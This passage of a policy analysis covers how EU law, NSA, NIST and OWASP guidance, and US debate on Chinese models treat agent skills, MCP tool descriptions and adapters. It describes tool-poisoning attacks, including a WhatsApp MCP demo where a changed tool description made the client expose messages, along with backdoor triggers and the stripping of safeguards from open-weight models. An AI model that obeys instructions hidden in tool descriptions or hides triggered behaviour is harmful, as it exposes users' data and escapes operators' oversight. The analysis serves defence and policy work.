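The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers hardware and software products sold in the EU. It requires manufacturers to draw up a bill of materials that lists at least a product's top-level dependencies. They don't have to publish the list, but the authorities can ask for it. Manufacturers must also take due care when they use third-party components, including open-source ones, in their products.

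Under the Act as adopted, most duties, including the component list, start on December 11, 2027. Reporting duties start earlier, on September 11, 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours.

The Act defines software as computer code, so a skill that consists only of instructions probably doesn't belong on the list, though a script in the same folder might. An adapter is harder to classify because it is a file of numbers that does nothing until a program loads it. A remote service counts as part of the product only if the manufacturer developed it or is responsible for it, which would usually exclude another company's calendar server and its tool descriptions.

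The reporting duty may cover more than the listing duty. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness in the product that a cyber threat can exploit, and an assistant that obeys instructions hidden in a tool description arguably has one. If so, a manufacturer could have to report an attack that used text it never had to list. Neither duty would cover a skill that makes an agent careless if its author meant no harm, since there is no attacker.

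### American guidance and federal purchasing

The most specific US government document is the NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026), a nonbinding guidance sheet.

The NSA warns that a server the user already trusts can often gain new abilities or access to new data without asking for approval again, and that users often don't find out. One of its examples is an attack that researchers demonstrated on an MCP agent for WhatsApp. They connected a second, malicious server to the same client. Its tool description was harmless at installation but changed to a hostile instruction after the server's second use. The client followed the instruction and exposed the user's messages. A check at installation would have missed the attack.

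The agency's recommendations are mostly ordinary security practice applied to MCP:

- keep an inventory of MCP agents and tools, with their versions and patch history
- let agents discover new tools only with a check on the tools' origin or authorization
- sign messages, and give them expiry times
- log every tool call with its exact parameters and, where feasible, a hash of the result
- treat each tool's output as untrusted, even if the tool passed an earlier review

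An inventory like this would include the calendar server but not necessarily the wording of its tool descriptions. The sheet doesn't cover skill files or adapters, and it doesn't call for operators to retest an agent's behavior when a tool changes.

In its 2024 guidance on developing generative AI securely, NIST, the US standards agency, recommends tracking the provenance of a model, its components and its derivatives. An adapter fits that description, but a skill written by a stranger doesn't. In January 2026, NIST asked the public for information on securing AI agents.

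In January 2026, the White House budget office withdrew a government-wide requirement that software suppliers attest to following secure development practices. Federal agencies can still ask for an attestation or a bill of materials, so what a supplier must disclose now varies by agency.

### OWASP's lists of risks

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of software security risks, covers all three kinds of component. The lists are not binding, but security teams often use them to decide what to check.

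| OWASP list | Relevant entry | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| MCP Top 10 | MCP03:2025, Tool Poisoning | Hostile tool descriptions and schemas |
| Top 10 for LLM Applications | LLM03:2025, Supply Chain | Third-party models, including LoRA adapters |
| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Tools, prompts, models and other agents loaded at run time |

The list for agentic applications also has separate entries for hijacked goals and poisoned memory. Its supply-chain entry comes closest to requiring a behavioral test. It advises operators to pin prompts, tools and settings by digest, introduce changes in stages, compare behavior before and after, and roll back if the behavior changes.

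That is good advice, but an operator could follow it by testing only the task the component is meant for. After an update to the meetings skill, the firm might check that the agent still books meetings correctly but not how it handles invoices. Requiring tests of unrelated tasks would be much more useful for finding changes in the agent's dispositions.

The next table compares how far the rules and guidance reach.

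| Rule or guidance | Status in December 2026 | Text-only skill | Remote tool description | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, supplier agreements | Start in December 2027 | In high-risk systems, unless open source | In high-risk systems, unless open source | In high-risk systems, unless open source |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | No | No | Only after an enormous amount of training |
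| Cyber Resilience Act, component list | Starts in December 2027 | Probably not | Probably not | Unclear |
| NSA guidance on MCP | Voluntary | No | Yes | No |
| NIST guidance on generative AI | Voluntary | No | No | Yes |
| OWASP lists | Voluntary | Yes, as a prompt | Yes | Yes |

### Should the rules depend on where a model comes from?

In the US, the political argument is mostly about Chinese models. On November 20, 2026, the chairmen of two House committees, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, released the results of an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the investigation began in April and looked at the models' origin, data and training. The investigators used Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, as examples.

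Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* that two House chairmen made 12 recommendations. None of these is law. The chairmen want to bar models developed in China from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also call for an AI bill of materials, a standard for where models come from, and systematic evaluation of Chinese models.

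In the foreword published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairmen argue that a company adopting a model also takes on the priorities and assumptions of the people who trained it, and that Chinese developers increasingly answer to Beijing. They compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. A model would be harder to find, because anyone can download it, adapt it, rename it and put it into another product without disclosing its origin.

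There is a good case for using origin this way. One of the chairmen's findings is that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. The backdoor experiments support the general point, since some models looked safe in every test that didn't contain the trigger. If a tester can't rule out a hidden behavior, it's reasonable to ask who could have put it there and whether a government could have ordered it. A rule about origin is also easy to apply, even before a buyer runs any tests.

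A model's origin is hard to determine. In Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* (2026), researchers at Cisco and its partner VAIL used fingerprints based on models' weights and on their behavior, and found that a model's publisher and the publisher's country do not reliably predict where the model came from technically. Cisco accepts that labeling a model by publisher and country helps identify the responsible developer and the laws that apply, but the label reflects only the last step in a chain that may cross several borders. Townsend (2026) writes in *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* that the label can hide both dependencies and inherited behavior.

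For example, Nvidia, an American company, built its OpenReasoning-Nemotron models on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. A rule based only on the publisher would allow them, but one based on the origin of the weights would not. The chairmen find that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, so a strict rule that also counted the source of training data would treat some Chinese models as partly American.

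A model's country of origin is also a poor predictor of the risks researchers have measured here. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tool-poisoning tests, attacks succeeded on average 25.4% of the time against the four Chinese open-weight models and 28.6% against the four American ones. With so few models, the difference means little. But the tests measured how often models obeyed planted text and did not check for deliberate backdoors, which are the chairmen's main worry.

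The chairmen also warn that someone could strip the safeguards from a powerful Chinese model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, because its weights are public. The same method could work on open-weight models from any country, including the United States.

A rule based on behavior would apply the same tests to every component. It could catch an American author's well-meant skill that makes an agent stop asking for approval, which a rule about Chinese models would miss. But it would be less effective against a backdoor with a secret trigger, so some restriction by origin seems defensible for base models in sensitive government systems. For skills, tool descriptions and adapters, the base model developer's country is mostly irrelevant, and test results matter more.

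The Trump administration has considered a milder measure. Reuters, in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), reported in November that officials at the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies disclose on their websites any use of Chinese models. This would apply to Airbnb, which uses Qwen for customer service. It wasn't clear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule. The notice might name the base model, but there is no sign that it would have to mention adapters or skills. In September, Congress was also advancing a bill to promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

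### Five reports, five rejections

Because the law requires so little, protection against hostile tool descriptions depends on what vendors choose to do. Before publishing their study, Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organizations responsible for software that passes tool descriptions to models, and the organizations rejected all five.

| Recipient | Subject of the report | Reason for rejecting it |
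|---|---|---|
| MCP's software development kit | Tools that change after approval | The host application should review tool calls |
| LangChain | Authenticity of tool data | The library is supposed to pass on the information exactly as it receives it |
| LangChain | Tool inputs that skip validation | The software works as intended |
| Microsoft, for AutoGen | Changes to a tool's schema | The attacker must already control a server, and the documentation describes servers as trusted |
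| deepset, for Haystack | Tool poisoning | Users should vet a server as they would any other outside service |

Microsoft's answer concerned its own AutoGen project, not AG2, the community version that Shaikh and Montaruli tested. deepset did agree to explain the risk more clearly in its documentation.

The vendors' argument is reasonable. The company that builds the application chooses the servers, knows what the agent is for and decides what it may do without approval. A general-purpose library lacks this information, so any check it ran on descriptions would often be wrong. Shaikh and Montaruli's own scanner missed more than half of the attack scenarios, which supports the vendors' argument.

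The maintainers of the MCP kit were also right that a notification can't protect users from a server that changes its tools, because the attacker controls the notification.

According to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*, the MCP specification states that the protocol can't enforce its principles on consent, privacy and tool safety, and leaves that to hosts, clients and servers.

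Shaikh and Montaruli reply that everyone in the chain holds someone else responsible, which leaves an "accountability vacuum". Treating a server as trusted makes sense if the operator wrote it, but many operators install servers written by strangers. In practice, they argue, the only deliberate defense that stopped attacks was the model's own training. No model provider contractually guarantees resistance to injection, and an update could weaken that resistance without the operator knowing.

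They also argue that the library could check descriptions against stored hashes with little overhead and warn the application about any change. Reviewing tool calls only partly replaces this check, because the person approving a call sees the proposed action but may not see the description that led to it. Agno, one of the frameworks they examined, can pause for confirmation before running a tool, but it doesn't inspect the description.

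In *MCP-DPT*, Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) sort attacks on MCP by which of six layers, from the model's provider to the registry, should be responsible for stopping them. They assign each attack a primary layer, the earliest point where someone has both the authority and the information to prevent it, and a secondary layer in case the first fails. They consider the host application especially important because it has access to the tools, the proposed action and the state of the system before the action is carried out. But they find that existing defenses concentrate on individual tools and leave gaps in the host application, the network connection and the supply chain.

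By that standard, both sides are partly right. Whether an instruction is harmful depends on the setting, so that decision belongs mainly with the application. But a library could detect changed descriptions for every application that uses it, without knowing the setting. Vercel's toolkit already provides functions for this.

EU law tends to hold the company that sells the finished product responsible. The AI Act puts the main duties on the provider of the finished high-risk system and exempts many open-source suppliers from the written agreements it requires between providers and suppliers. The Cyber Resilience Act requires a product's manufacturer to take care over the components it builds in. A company that sells an assistant in the EU will therefore find it hard to blame a free library for passing on a hostile description, even if the library could have detected the change more easily.
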